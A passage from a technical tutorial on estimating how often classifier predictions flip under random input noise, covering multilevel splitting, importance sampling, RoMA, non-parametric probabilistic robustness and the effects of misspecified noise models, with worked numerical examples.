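### A worked protocol

The following protocol applies these checks to the insurance company's threshold of 0.95, which corresponds to a flip probability of 0.05.

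1. Test the program on a problem with an exact answer. For the linear example, a million draws should give a flip probability between 0.0382 and 0.0389 about 95% of the time. Entering the variance by mistake would give 0.014. A second linear example with correlated noise tests whether the program handles covariances correctly.
2. Carry out 20 runs of 10,000 draws per test point, with a different seed for each run and fresh perturbations for each test point. Save the number of flips each time.
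3. Compare the standard deviation across runs with the binomial prediction. If many test points have ratios outside the range from 0.68 to 1.31, find the cause before using the results. For points with very few flips, compare the counts directly with a binomial distribution.
4. Combine the 200,000 draws for each test point and calculate an exact binomial interval with 97.5% confidence. An applicant with 7,710 flips has an estimate of 0.0386 and an interval from 0.0376 to 0.0395, so the prediction passes. An applicant with 9,840 flips has an estimate of 0.0492 and an interval from 0.0481 to 0.0503, which includes the threshold.
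5. For each undecided test point, take a million new draws and calculate another 97.5% interval from these alone. If the second applicant has 48,900 flips this time, the interval runs from 0.0484 to 0.0494 and the prediction passes. Using 97.5% intervals at both stages keeps the total chance of a wrong decision for each applicant at or below 5%. If the new interval still includes the threshold, send the case to the human assessor.
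6. Report the noise model, the number of draws, the final intervals and the largest difference between runs, and list the test points that remained undecided.

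## When changed predictions are too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling requires many draws when flips are rare. With N draws and a flip probability of p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 flips, or 100/p draws. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million draws. At 0.003 seconds per draw, a typical speed for a large image network, a single test point would take about three and a half days.

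Many users do not need to estimate probabilities this small. An insurance company that accepts a flip probability of 0.05 does not need to know whether the real value is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Safety engineers sometimes need to know. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) cite aviation guidance that an extremely improbable failure should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and they want comparable figures for neural networks. Plain sampling would need 100 billion draws to estimate a flip probability of 10⁻⁹.

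Several methods need far fewer runs of the classifier, but each requires more than the predicted labels. Bai and Lam point out that the faster methods rely heavily on assumptions about the model and plain sampling can be better when computing power is plentiful.

### How multilevel splitting works

Multilevel splitting expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951, in a paper on particle transmission, and Webb and colleagues adapted a later version to neural networks. Each perturbed copy of the input gets a score, which is the highest output among the other classes minus the output of the original class. The score reaches zero when the prediction changes. A copy that scores −0.1 is therefore closer to changing than one that scores −5, but plain sampling counts both as unchanged.

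The algorithm has these steps:

1. Draw N copies from the noise model and calculate their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of copies reach, and record the pass fraction of 0.1.
3. Discard the copies below the level. Duplicate randomly chosen survivors until there are N copies again.
4. Move every copy M times in small random steps, so that the duplicates spread out.
5. Set a higher level that the top 10% of the moved copies reach, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
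6. When the next level would be zero or higher, set it to exactly zero and record the fraction of copies that reach it.
7. Multiply all the pass fractions.

Each fraction estimates the probability that a copy reaches one level, given that it has reached the previous one. A copy must reach every lower level before it can reach zero, so the product of these fractions estimates the flip probability.

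The moves in step 4 form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each position depends only on the one before. The algorithm proposes a small change to a copy and rejects it if the score would fall below the current level. Otherwise, it accepts the change if the noise density is at least as high at the new position as at the old one. If the density is lower, it accepts with a probability equal to the new density divided by the old. After enough moves, the copies follow the noise model restricted to inputs that score at or above the level. Without the density comparison, they would drift towards perturbations that the noise rarely produces.

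If no perturbation can flip the prediction, the levels keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and return zero when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. This zero does not prove that no flip exists. When the estimate is positive, the method always produces flipped copies that the analyst can inspect.

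### An example with invented pass fractions

The linear classifier from the first section predicts class 1 if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0. With the test point (1, 1) and the noise in each feature reduced to a standard deviation of 0.3, the exact flip probability is Φ(−2/0.424) = 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. The score can be −(x₁ + x₂), which is −2 at the test point. The levels and pass fractions below are invented, but a run with 1,000 copies could look like this:

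| Stage | Level | Copies that reach it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.45 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.02 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.69 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 134 | 0.00000134 |

The estimate is 1.34 × 10⁻⁶, about 10% too high. If the copies at every stage were independent, a stage with pass fraction P would contribute (1 − P)/(NP) to the squared relative error, and the six stages together would give a relative error of about 23%. With 100 moves per copy after each of the first five stages, the run uses 501,000 classifier calls, while plain sampling would need about 16 million for the same accuracy. If the flip probability were ten times smaller, plain sampling would need ten times as many draws, but splitting would need only one more stage.

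### The comparison with ten billion draws

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties, each stating how the network should behave in some region of the input space. Formal verification had already shown that 172 could be violated and 328 could not. For each property, Webb and colleagues estimated the probability that a random input from the region violates it, using 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per stage. They compared the results with plain sampling of 10¹⁰ inputs.

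Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Plain sampling also returned zero for eight of the other 172, while splitting found violations of all 172. For the more common violations, the two methods gave matching probabilities. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property, and splitting typically took about 3 seconds.

The difference in time depends on the number of plain draws, which was ten billion for every property, although many would have needed far fewer. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves, each new stage of splitting takes ten million classifier calls. Even if the copies were perfectly independent, splitting would need about 30 million calls to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴, while plain sampling would need only about 3 million for the same accuracy. For 10⁻⁹, splitting would need about 80 million calls and plain sampling about 120 billion. Splitting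 with these settings is therefore worthwhile only for very rare flips.

Webb and colleagues then estimated flip probabilities for image classifiers. 250 moves per stage gave acceptable results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but CIFAR-10 images needed longer chains for similar accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many features, and a Markov chain, unlike plain sampling, may need more steps in a larger space.

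### Replacing one copy at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant called the "last particle" method. At each step, the algorithm removes the copy with the lowest score and makes that score the new level. It then duplicates one of the remaining copies and moves the duplicate without letting its score fall below the new level. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, and the process ends when the classifier's prediction has changed for all N copies.

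Tit and colleagues mainly use the method to test whether the flip probability is below a limit. With two copies and a flip probability of 10⁻¹⁰, both copies flip after 2 × ln(10¹⁰) ≈ 46 steps on average. If they have not both flipped after 64 steps, one can conclude that the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰, with at most a 1% chance of error. A limit of 10⁻³⁰ requires 167 steps. At 50 moves per step, these tests take about 3,200 and 8,350 classifier calls. The 1% bound assumes that each replacement is independent of the other copies, which is only approximately true after a finite number of moves.

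Two copies are too few for a precise estimate. Under the same assumption, the relative error is √(p^(−1/N) − 1), which is about 3,200% for a flip probability of 10⁻⁶ and two copies. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 1,400 copies and nearly a million classifier calls, about a hundredth of the calls plain sampling would take for the same error.

Tit and colleagues represent the noise with standard normal numbers. A move replaces each number z with (z + sg)/√(1 + s²), where g is a fresh standard normal number and s controls the size of the move. The result is again standard normal. The program then transforms the numbers into a perturbation, so the method also works for the NORTA noise models described earlier. It can work with a simulator too, if the analyst can store and change the random numbers the simulator uses.

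On 225 combinations of networks and properties from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method also certified nine that a formal verifier had rejected, and all its decisions were the same in ten repetitions. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine disagreements to the probability limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, which they consider too high to rule out these violations. If they are right, the nine decisions are correct as statements about probability, and violations that rare would hardly matter under natural noise. But the chains could also have missed larger regions of violations in every repetition, which would give the same identical results.

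### Using gradients to guide the moves

Random moves are inefficient when only a few directions lead towards a changed prediction. A neural network's gradient shows how its score changes with each feature, and computing it takes about as much work as running the network once or twice more. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient to choose better moves.

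The 2023 method gives a copy with score s below zero the weight e^(βs) and every flipped copy the weight 1. It uses these weights instead of hard levels because a gradient is of little use at a sudden cutoff. At β = 0, all copies count equally. As β increases, copies far from a flip count less, until only flipped copies remain. The algorithm raises β in stages, resamples the copies at each stage, and multiplies together the average weight changes.

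Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the copies between stages. It simulates each copy as a ball rolling over a landscape after a random push, where the slope depends on the noise density and the score. An acceptance test then corrects for errors in the simulated motion. A simpler version, with one gradient step per proposal, was slightly more efficient in several experiments.

Tit and colleagues compared gradient-based methods with splitting, counting each gradient as two classifier calls. On a linear problem with a known probability, gradients had a small advantage at 10⁻⁶ that disappeared with more calls, and a clear advantage at 10⁻¹². For one MNIST image with a flip probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, Webb and colleagues' version of splitting needed at least 500 moves per stage to approach the reference value, while the gradient method needed about ten.

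Splitting gave estimates that were far too low when it used too few moves. The duplicates then stay close to the copies they came from, so the scores barely rise, but every stage still divides the estimate by ten. On a photograph classified by ResNet18, splitting returned zero even with the larger settings that Tit and colleagues tried, whereas their reference value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

These reference values come from long runs of the gradient method itself, so they are not an independent check on it. Checking the ResNet18 value to within 10% by plain sampling would take about nine billion draws. The comparison also used much smaller sets of copies than the 10,000 in Webb and colleagues' main experiments. The comparison shows that short chains are dangerous, but it may exaggerate how badly splitting performs with generous settings.

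More recent comparisons of these estimators would be useful. Zhao wrote in 2025 that probabilistic robustness had no benchmark and listed benchmarking evaluation methods as an open problem. PRBench, also from 2025, compares training methods instead.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws noisy copies of the input from a new distribution that produces more flipped predictions, then weights each flip to correct for the change. The weight is f/g, where f is the copy's density under the noise model and g is its density under the new distribution. A flipped copy that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the noise model counts as 1/1,000 of a flip.

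The nearest changed prediction can be an excellent place to draw samples, even though it is an unreliable robustness score. In the linear example with standard deviation 0.3, the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0). If the analyst centred the distribution there, half the copies would flip, and one that landed exactly at (0, 0) would count as 0.000015 flips. About 530 draws would give a relative error of 10%, compared with 82 million for plain sampling.

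Importance sampling is risky when flips occur in separate regions. Suppose a classifier has one feature with standard normal noise, and its label changes above 4 or below −4.2. These regions have probabilities of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst centres the samples on 4, practically none will fall below −4.2, so the estimate will be about 30% too low. If a sample did fall there, its weight would be at least 59 billion, which would make the estimate far too high.

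Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, avoid this by searching for every important region. An optimisation program finds the input with the highest noise density that changes the prediction, excludes the part of the space beyond it, and repeats the search until no such inputs remain. They then sample from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found. The noise must be normal or a mixture of normal distributions. The classifier must be piecewise linear, such as a random forest or a network with ReLU activation, and its full structure must be known.

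Finding all the points may be infeasible for a large network. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that doing so is often unnecessary. If the second region in the example began at −6 instead of −4.2, missing it would lower the estimate by only 0.003%. The chance of a sample landing there and distorting the estimate would also be negligible. They still recommend including all the points where possible, because leaving some out risks underestimation.

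### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) can estimate how often predictions change even if none change in the sample. Levy and Katz draw a few hundred or a few thousand noisy copies of the input by plain sampling. For each copy, they record the highest confidence the network gives to any label other than the original. They then fit a normal distribution to these values and calculate the probability that this confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%.

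In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the fitted distribution has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and they report a robustness of 95.91%. This overstates the probability that the label stays the same, because their measure ignores changed labels with a confidence below the threshold. Confidences add up to 1, so a label with more than 0.5 must be the predicted one. The fitted distribution gives another label more than 0.5 in 49% of copies, so the flip probability is at least 0.49. An analyst could estimate the probability of flips at any confidence by fitting the curve to the score used in splitting instead.

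RoMA assumes that the confidence values are normally distributed. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images passed a test for normality at first. For the others, Levy and Katz apply a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the values to a suitable power, and test again. If the transformed values also fail, RoMA gives no answer. This happened for about 18% of queries in one experiment and 10% in another.

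A sample of 1,000 draws contains almost no information about events with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the test cannot guarantee that the results are sound, although Levy and Katz regard it as a guarantee. A normal distribution gives that probability to values more than six standard deviations above the mean. A t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, gives those values a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 400 times as much. A sample of 1,000 would usually be too small to tell the two distributions apart.

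Even when the assumption is correct, small errors in the fitted curve can cause large relative errors in the estimated tail probability. In the linear example, the score is exactly normal and the flip probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but 95% of estimates from 1,000 draws would fall between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. RoMA's algorithm returns a single number without an interval.

### Which classifiers each method can handle

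The choice often depends on how much access the analyst has to the classifier:

| Method | Access to the classifier | Noise model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Labels | Any the analyst can simulate | Too many draws for rare flips |
| Multilevel splitting | Scores | Known density | Underestimates when chains are too short |
| Last particle | Scores | Built from normal numbers | Runs one step at a time, so it makes poor use of graphics processors |
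| Gradient-guided sampling | Scores and gradients | Built from normal numbers | Cannot handle random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers |
| Importance sampling (Bai and colleagues' 2020 version) | Full structure | Normal or a mixture of normals | The search may be infeasible for large networks |
| RoMA | Confidence scores | Any the analyst can simulate | Depends on the assumed shape of the tail |

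Splitting also works poorly if the score takes only a few values. For example, a random forest that counts the votes of ten trees has at most 11 possible vote counts for a class. Many copies then have equal scores, and the levels cannot rise in small steps.

### Judging the error of a rare-flip estimate

Many copies in a splitting run descend from the same few survivors, so the analyst has to measure the error by repeating the run instead of using the binomial formula. Webb and colleagues used 30 runs, and Tit and colleagues used 50 to 200 in their 2023 experiments.

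The analyst should average the probabilities across runs, not their logarithms. An estimator can be correct on average even though most runs give a value much too low. With the last-particle method, two copies and a flip probability of 10⁻⁶, the median estimate would be about 7 × 10⁻⁹, even with perfect sampling. A few very large estimates bring the average up to the correct value. If a handful of runs dominate the average, the analyst should use more copies per run.

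More runs do not correct the error from short chains. The analyst can check for this error by doubling the number of moves and seeing whether the estimate rises. The analyst can also increase the noise until flips are common enough for plain sampling and compare the two methods there, as Webb and colleagues did for image classifiers. Agreement at that noise level is encouraging, but rarer flips need longer chains.

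The hardest error to detect occurs when every run misses the same flip region. Splitting keeps the copies with the highest scores early on, so it favours regions where the score rises gradually as copies get closer. A small region surrounded by confident predictions of the original label may lose all its nearby copies at the first level. If there are two flip regions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and every run finds only the same one, the runs will give consistent estimates of about 10⁻⁶, half the correct value.

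A search for counterfactuals (inputs that change the prediction) can expose some of these mistakes. The analyst starts the search from several points and compares the counterfactuals it finds with the flipped copies from splitting. If a counterfactual is far from all the flipped copies, the analyst can sample around it and use importance weights to estimate how much probability the splitting runs missed.

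## What a wrong noise model does to the estimate

More draws make the estimate more precise, but if the actual noise differs from the analyst's noise model, the estimate converges on the wrong value. In the linear example with the test point (1, 1), the prediction flips when the two errors add up to −2 or less. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.8 in each feature, the flip probability is 0.0385.

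Suppose the analyst has both standard deviations right, but the two errors actually have a correlation of ρ. Their sum has a variance of 1.28(1 + ρ), so the flip probability is Φ(−2/√(1.28(1 + ρ))). With ρ = −0.8, the errors usually have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the flip probability is only 0.00004. With ρ = 0.8, the errors usually reinforce each other, and the flip probability is 0.094.

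With 10,000 draws from the independent model, the standard error is 0.0019, so the estimate of 0.0385 is nearly 30 standard errors below the true value of 0.094. The analyst would report a 95% interval of about 0.035 to 0.042. A million draws would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 0.0385.

Smaller mistakes matter too:

| Actual noise | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| As assumed (independent, mean 0, standard deviation 0.8) | 0.0385 |
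| Correlation of 0.2 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation of 0.88 in each feature | 0.054 |
| Mean of −0.1 in each feature | 0.056 |

Any of these three mistakes would hide that the prediction exceeds the insurance company's limit of 0.05, and they are easy to make. A standard deviation calculated from 20 repeated readings has a typical error of about 16%. A correlation is harder to measure. If 50 paired measurements show no correlation, the 95% interval still runs from −0.28 to 0.28, which corresponds to flip probabilities from 0.019 to 0.059. Narrowing this range to the width of the sampling interval from 10,000 draws would take about 1,500 paired measurements.

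The noise can also change after the analyst has measured it. Scher and Trügler point out that the perturbations in practice may differ from the modeled ones. If a sensor ages and the standard deviation of its noise rises from 0.8 to 0.88, an estimate that was correct at 0.8 becomes too low.

### Heavier tails

The shape of the noise matters most for predictions that seem very robust. The table compares normal noise with t-distributed noise, which has heavier tails, for test points at different distances from a flat boundary. Both kinds of noise have the same variance, and the t-distribution has 5 degrees of freedom.

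| Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations | Flip probability, normal noise | Flip probability, t-distributed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0018 |

When an input is two standard deviations from the boundary, the two noise models give almost the same flip probability. At four standard deviations, normal noise flips the prediction about 3 times in 100,000 and t-distributed noise about 1.8 times in 1,000, which is 56 times as often. The difference matters to an engineer who needs a flip probability below 0.0001, but not to a company with a limit of 0.05.

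A modest sample of errors often won't show the heavier tail. Under this t-distribution, about 70% of samples of 100 errors contain none larger than four standard deviations. The methods for rare flips in the previous section don't help, because they calculate the tail probability of the assumed noise.

### A limit on the error

The total variation distance limits how far a wrong noise model can move the flip probability. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For an assumed density p and a true density q, it equals

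TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(ε) − q(ε)| dε.

The perturbations that flip a prediction form one such set. The assumed and true probabilities of this set are the assumed and true flip probabilities, so they cannot differ by more than TV(p, q). Wang and colleagues include this bound in an appendix. Adding the sampling error gives

|estimate − true flip probability| ≤ |estimate − flip probability under the assumed noise| + TV(p, q).

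Increasing the number of draws shrinks the first term on the right but does not affect the second.

The bound is most useful when the noise model leaves out something rare. Suppose clerks misplace a decimal point in one record out of 500 and the analyst forgets to include this error. The true noise matches the assumed noise 99.8% of the time, so the total variation distance is at most 0.002. If a prediction's flip probability is 0.03 under the assumed noise, it is at most 0.032 under the true noise, which is still below the limit of 0.05. But if the flip probability is 0.00004 under the assumed noise, the true value could be about 50 times higher.

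For more general mistakes, the bound can be very loose. The distance between independent noise and noise with a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.39, but the flip probability in the linear example changes by only 0.055. The bound is this loose because it holds for every classifier, including one that changes its label exactly where the assumed noise model puts too little probability. Calculating the bound also requires the true distribution, which the analyst does not have. An analyst who can describe a plausible alternative should estimate the flip probability under it directly.

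### Equal noise in different directions

Scher and Trügler used two kinds of noise with their classifiers on the Iris and Ionosphere datasets. In their main experiments, the noise was independent and equally large for every feature, so its covariance matrix was a multiple of the identity matrix. They also used a random covariance matrix AᵀA, where A is a square matrix of independent standard normal numbers. They gave both kinds of matrix the same trace (the sum of the variances), but the random matrix spread the variance unevenly over the features and made the errors correlated.

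The robustness estimates changed for Iris but were very similar for Ionosphere. Scher and Trügler give no figures for the size of the change. They conclude that accurate estimates require knowing the expected perturbations, even for a real trained classifier.

The paper does not explain why the datasets differ, but the number of features may be one reason. With a flat boundary, only the noise variance perpendicular to the boundary matters. On average, a random matrix of this kind gives the same variance in that direction as the identity matrix. The standard deviation of this variance is 58% of its average for Iris, which has four features, and 25% for Ionosphere, which has 32. A random matrix is therefore less likely to change the variance much when there are many features.

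The classifiers may also have contributed. The shallow trees in the Iris forest may rely mainly on one or two features whose noise the random matrix happened to raise or lower, while the Ionosphere network can combine all 32 features. Most Ionosphere test points may also have been so far from the boundary that both noise models gave values near 1. All of these explanations are conjecture. Testing many random matrices, with the same type of classifier on both datasets, would help to distinguish them.

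Correlations can still matter when there are many features, despite the Ionosphere result, because errors with a common cause can be much more strongly aligned than they would be under a random covariance matrix. Suppose 32 features have equal noise variances and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. If a classifier adds up all the features, the noise in the sum has 16.5 times the variance it would have with independent errors, although the trace of the covariance matrix is the same.

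### The lowest robustness over a set of noise models

Wang and colleagues argue that analysts rarely know the noise distribution and should not have to assume one. In a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, they propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR). The analyst specifies a set Q of admissible noise distributions, and NPPR is the lowest robustness that any of them gives:

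NPPR(x) = inf Pr( f(x + ε) = y ), over all distributions of ε in Q,

where y is the true label and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum if there is one. The method is "non-parametric" because the definition does not require the noise to have a particular form, such as a normal distribution.

If the perturbations in Q cannot leave a ball of fixed size, and Q includes the single noise model that an analyst would otherwise have used, then

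adversarial robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ probabilistic robustness.

Here adversarial robustness is 1 if the prediction is correct under every perturbation in the ball and 0 otherwise. The right-hand inequality holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value for any member. The left-hand inequality holds because, if no perturbation in the ball causes an error, sampling from any distribution over the ball cannot produce one.

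Searching every possible distribution is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian mixture picks one of several normal distributions at random and draws from it. Their estimator works as follows:

1. A small neural network receives a summary of the image and outputs the probabilities, means and covariances of 3, 7 or 12 normal distributions.
2. The program draws perturbations from this mixture in a space with 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarges them to the size of the image, and limits the change to each pixel.
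3. It adds the perturbations to training images that the classifier gets right, and measures how far the score of the correct class is above the highest score of any other class.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the small network to reduce this margin. The classifier itself does not change.
5. After 50 passes through the training data, the program draws new perturbations for the correctly classified test images and calculates the share that keep their label.

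The search needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not work with labels alone. On one graphics card, the 50 passes would take about an hour for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 and about 14 hours for VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues tested four types of network on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They let each pixel change by at most 16/255 of the brightness range. They compared NPPR with robustness under three fixed noise models and with adversarial robustness, which they measured using AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. The table gives their results for two of the networks, in percent.

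| Dataset and network | Adversarial | NPPR | Laplace noise | Normal noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.00 | 76.29 | 95.13 | 95.28 | 97.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.00 | 86.84 | 92.23 | 92.42 | 94.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.02 | 58.65 | 86.17 | 86.51 | 91.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.01 | 58.93 | 80.31 | 80.73 | 86.78 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.00 | 53.20 | 92.07 | 92.26 | 95.17 |
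| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.00 | 64.46 | 91.90 | 92.09 | 95.19 |

In all 12 combinations of network and dataset, NPPR was below the lowest of the three fixed-noise results, by 5 to 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 21 to 28 on CIFAR-100 and 27 to 39 on Tiny ImageNet. The fixed-noise results differed from one another by only 2 to 8 points, so comparing only a few standard distributions would have greatly understated the effect of the noise model.

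The gaps are slightly uncertain because Wang and colleagues may have calculated the two kinds of result differently. In a separate table for adversarially trained networks, some fixed-noise results are just above 100%, which is impossible for a share of correctly classified images. These results may be accuracy under noise divided by accuracy without noise, which can exceed 100% because noise sometimes corrects a mistake.

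### Choosing the set still takes judgement

NPPR requires choosing a set of distributions, Q, instead of a single one, and the result depends heavily on that set. Wang and colleagues prove that if Q contains every distribution on the ball, NPPR equals adversarial robustness. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on a single perturbation that causes an error. AutoAttack found such a perturbation for almost every image in the table, so NPPR with an unrestricted set would be close to zero.

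In the linear example, the highest flip probability depends on the set in the same way:

| Noise that the set allows | Highest flip probability |
|---|---|
| Independent normal noise, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.0385 |
| Normal noise, standard deviation 0.8, correlation from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.0605 |
| Uncorrelated noise of any shape, mean 0, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.242 |
| Any noise with a length of at most 2 | 1 |

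The third value comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a variable falls far below its mean when only its variance is known. The worst case is a distribution that puts 24.2% of its probability exactly on the boundary, which a real instrument is unlikely to produce. An expert has to decide whether to exclude such cases.

The size limit matters just as much. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, NPPR was 96.77% when pixels could change by 4/255, 90.98% at 8/255 and 76.27% at 16/255. Robustness to uniform noise fell only from 99.71% to 97.26%. Zhao, a co-author of the NPPR paper, wrote in 2025 that the perturbation distribution should reflect how the system will be used and that the size limit should come from the system's specifications. NPPR still requires this modeling, which he says has to be done case by case.

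Part of the restriction in these experiments comes from the software, which generates perturbations in a small space and then enlarges them. This tends to make them smooth, so the search cannot easily produce detailed patterns. When Wang and colleagues left out the enlargement step, NPPR for ResNet18 at 16/255 fell from 76.27% to 51.76%. With noise that depended only on the image's class, it fell to 36.92%. They excluded this version from their main experiments because it required a lot of computation and was unstable, not because the noise was implausible.

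### The search can miss the minimum

Wang and colleagues describe NPPR as a lower bound on robustness, but their estimator gives an upper bound on the true minimum because it searches only Gaussian mixtures, and a more harmful distribution may exist outside that family. They show that the resulting gap is at most the largest total variation distance between any admissible distribution and its closest mixture. This guarantees little if the admissible set is broad, since a distribution concentrated on one perturbation has a distance of 1 from every continuous mixture.

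The search also fails to find the worst mixture. Noise models that may depend on the image include those that are the same for every image, so allowing this dependence cannot raise the minimum, as Wang and colleagues also prove. But with seven components, the image-dependent search gave 84.17% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, while the search with the same noise for every image gave 73.25%. The image-dependent figure is therefore at least 10.9 points too high. The main results, which use noise that depends on both the image and its class, gave about 76.3%. Noise that depends on the class alone gave 64.88%, so the main figure is also at least 11 points above the minimum.

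Some of the differences between classifiers may also come from the search. The small network that proposes the noise normally takes its summary of each image from the classifier under test. On CIFAR-10, all four classifiers scored between 86.0% and 86.8% when the summaries came from ResNet50, but between 75.0% and 80.1% when they came from ResNet18. ResNet50's high score in the main table is partly due to a less effective search, since using ResNet18's summaries lowered it from 86.8% to 80.1%.

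Ordinary image changes can reduce accuracy more than the noise that the search finds. Wang and colleagues applied mild motion blur to the same test sets. For 7 of the 12 normally trained networks and all nine adversarially trained ones, accuracy under blur, as a share of clean accuracy, was below the NPPR estimate. For the normally trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, it was 33.78%, compared with an NPPR of 53.20%. Blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255, so these results are consistent with the theory. But a user who treated the estimate as a worst case for a moving camera would overestimate the network's robustness.

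NPPR is therefore more useful for finding harmful noise than as a guarantee. If it finds a noise distribution that changes many predictions, the analyst can show samples to an expert and ask whether such input errors could occur. If they could, the original noise model was too favourable.

### Reporting a range over plausible models

A simpler approach is to list several plausible noise models, estimate the flip probability under each, and report the lowest and highest values. This needs only the classifier's predicted labels, and an expert can defend every model on the list.

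In the linear example, an expert might believe that the standard deviation is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the correlation between −0.3 and 0.3. The flip probability then ranges from 0.008 to 0.084. This range includes the insurance company's limit of 0.05, so the company cannot tell whether the prediction meets the limit, and should either measure the noise better or send the case to a human assessor. For a test point at (2, 2), the highest flip probability is 0.003, so the prediction meets the limit under every model on the list. More precise information about the noise would not change that decision.

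The analyst can often reuse the draws from the first model by giving each draw that flips the prediction an importance weight for the alternative model. This needs no further runs of the classifier, but it works badly when the alternative noise is much wider. For normal noise, the weights have infinite variance if the alternative has at least twice the original variance in any direction. New draws are safer in that case.

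A range can give false reassurance if the models on the list are too similar. Normal, uniform and Laplace noise gave similar results for most networks in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but none of these models resembles motion blur. It is better to vary the most uncertain features of the noise, such as its size, correlations and rare large errors, than to try several standard distributions that all have independent errors. For applicants close to the limit, an NPPR search may then find harmful cases that the list missed.

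### Checking predicted flips against repeated measurements

Ranges and worst cases still depend on what the analyst considers plausible. Repeated measurements test the noise model against real errors. A laboratory can measure the same samples twice, run the classifier on both readings, and count how many labels change. If the noise model is right, that count should be close to the sum of the predicted flip probabilities.

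A predicted flip probability that is compared with repeat readings has to be the probability for a repeat reading, not for the unknown true value. In the earlier screening example with widely spread true values, the flip probability was 0.023 for the true value and 0.079 for a repeat reading. An analyst who compared the first figure with real repeats would see more than three times as many flips as expected and might mistakenly conclude that the estimated size of the errors was wrong.

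Detecting a wrong noise model by counting flips takes many repeated measurements. Suppose a laboratory repeats the measurement for 500 test points, each with a predicted flip probability of 0.0385. It should expect about 19 flips, with between 11 and 28 in roughly 95% of such studies. If the true probability is 0.094, it will see about 47 flips and the mistake will be obvious. If the true probability is 0.053, it will see about 27, which is still consistent with the prediction. Detecting the smaller mistake reliably would take about 1,500 repeated measurements.

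The differences between the readings contain more information than the flips. With 500 pairs, the laboratory could estimate the correlation between two errors to within about 0.09, so it would easily notice a correlation of 0.2. It makes sense to use the differences to correct the noise model and then count flips to check the whole calculation, because the count covers everything that affects the label, including errors in features the analyst assumed to be exact.

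Repeated measurements, like repeated runs, do not reveal any error they share, such as the calibration error of a single machine. Using different machines, operators and days makes the comparison more realistic. Even then, confirming a flip probability of 0.0001 by repeated measurement requires tens of thousands of samples.

Published comparisons between predicted flips and flips across real repeated measurements seem to be rare. Iris and Ionosphere cannot provide one because they contain only one set of measurements for each flower or radar signal. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces a dataset that comes closer, with about 202,000 pictures taken by a real camera in a controlled studio. The lights were on or off, and the sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture varied. One sample appears in 56 versions. An analyst could compare the label changes between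 these versions with the changes that simulated camera noise predicts. The share of changed labels would not be a flip probability for ordinary use, because the dataset's developers chose the settings to cover a wide range, not to match how often photographers use them.

### Synthetic and natural changes to images

There is more evidence on the related question of whether classifiers that withstand simulated changes also withstand natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The networks are now old, but the method is still useful because it separates robustness from general accuracy.

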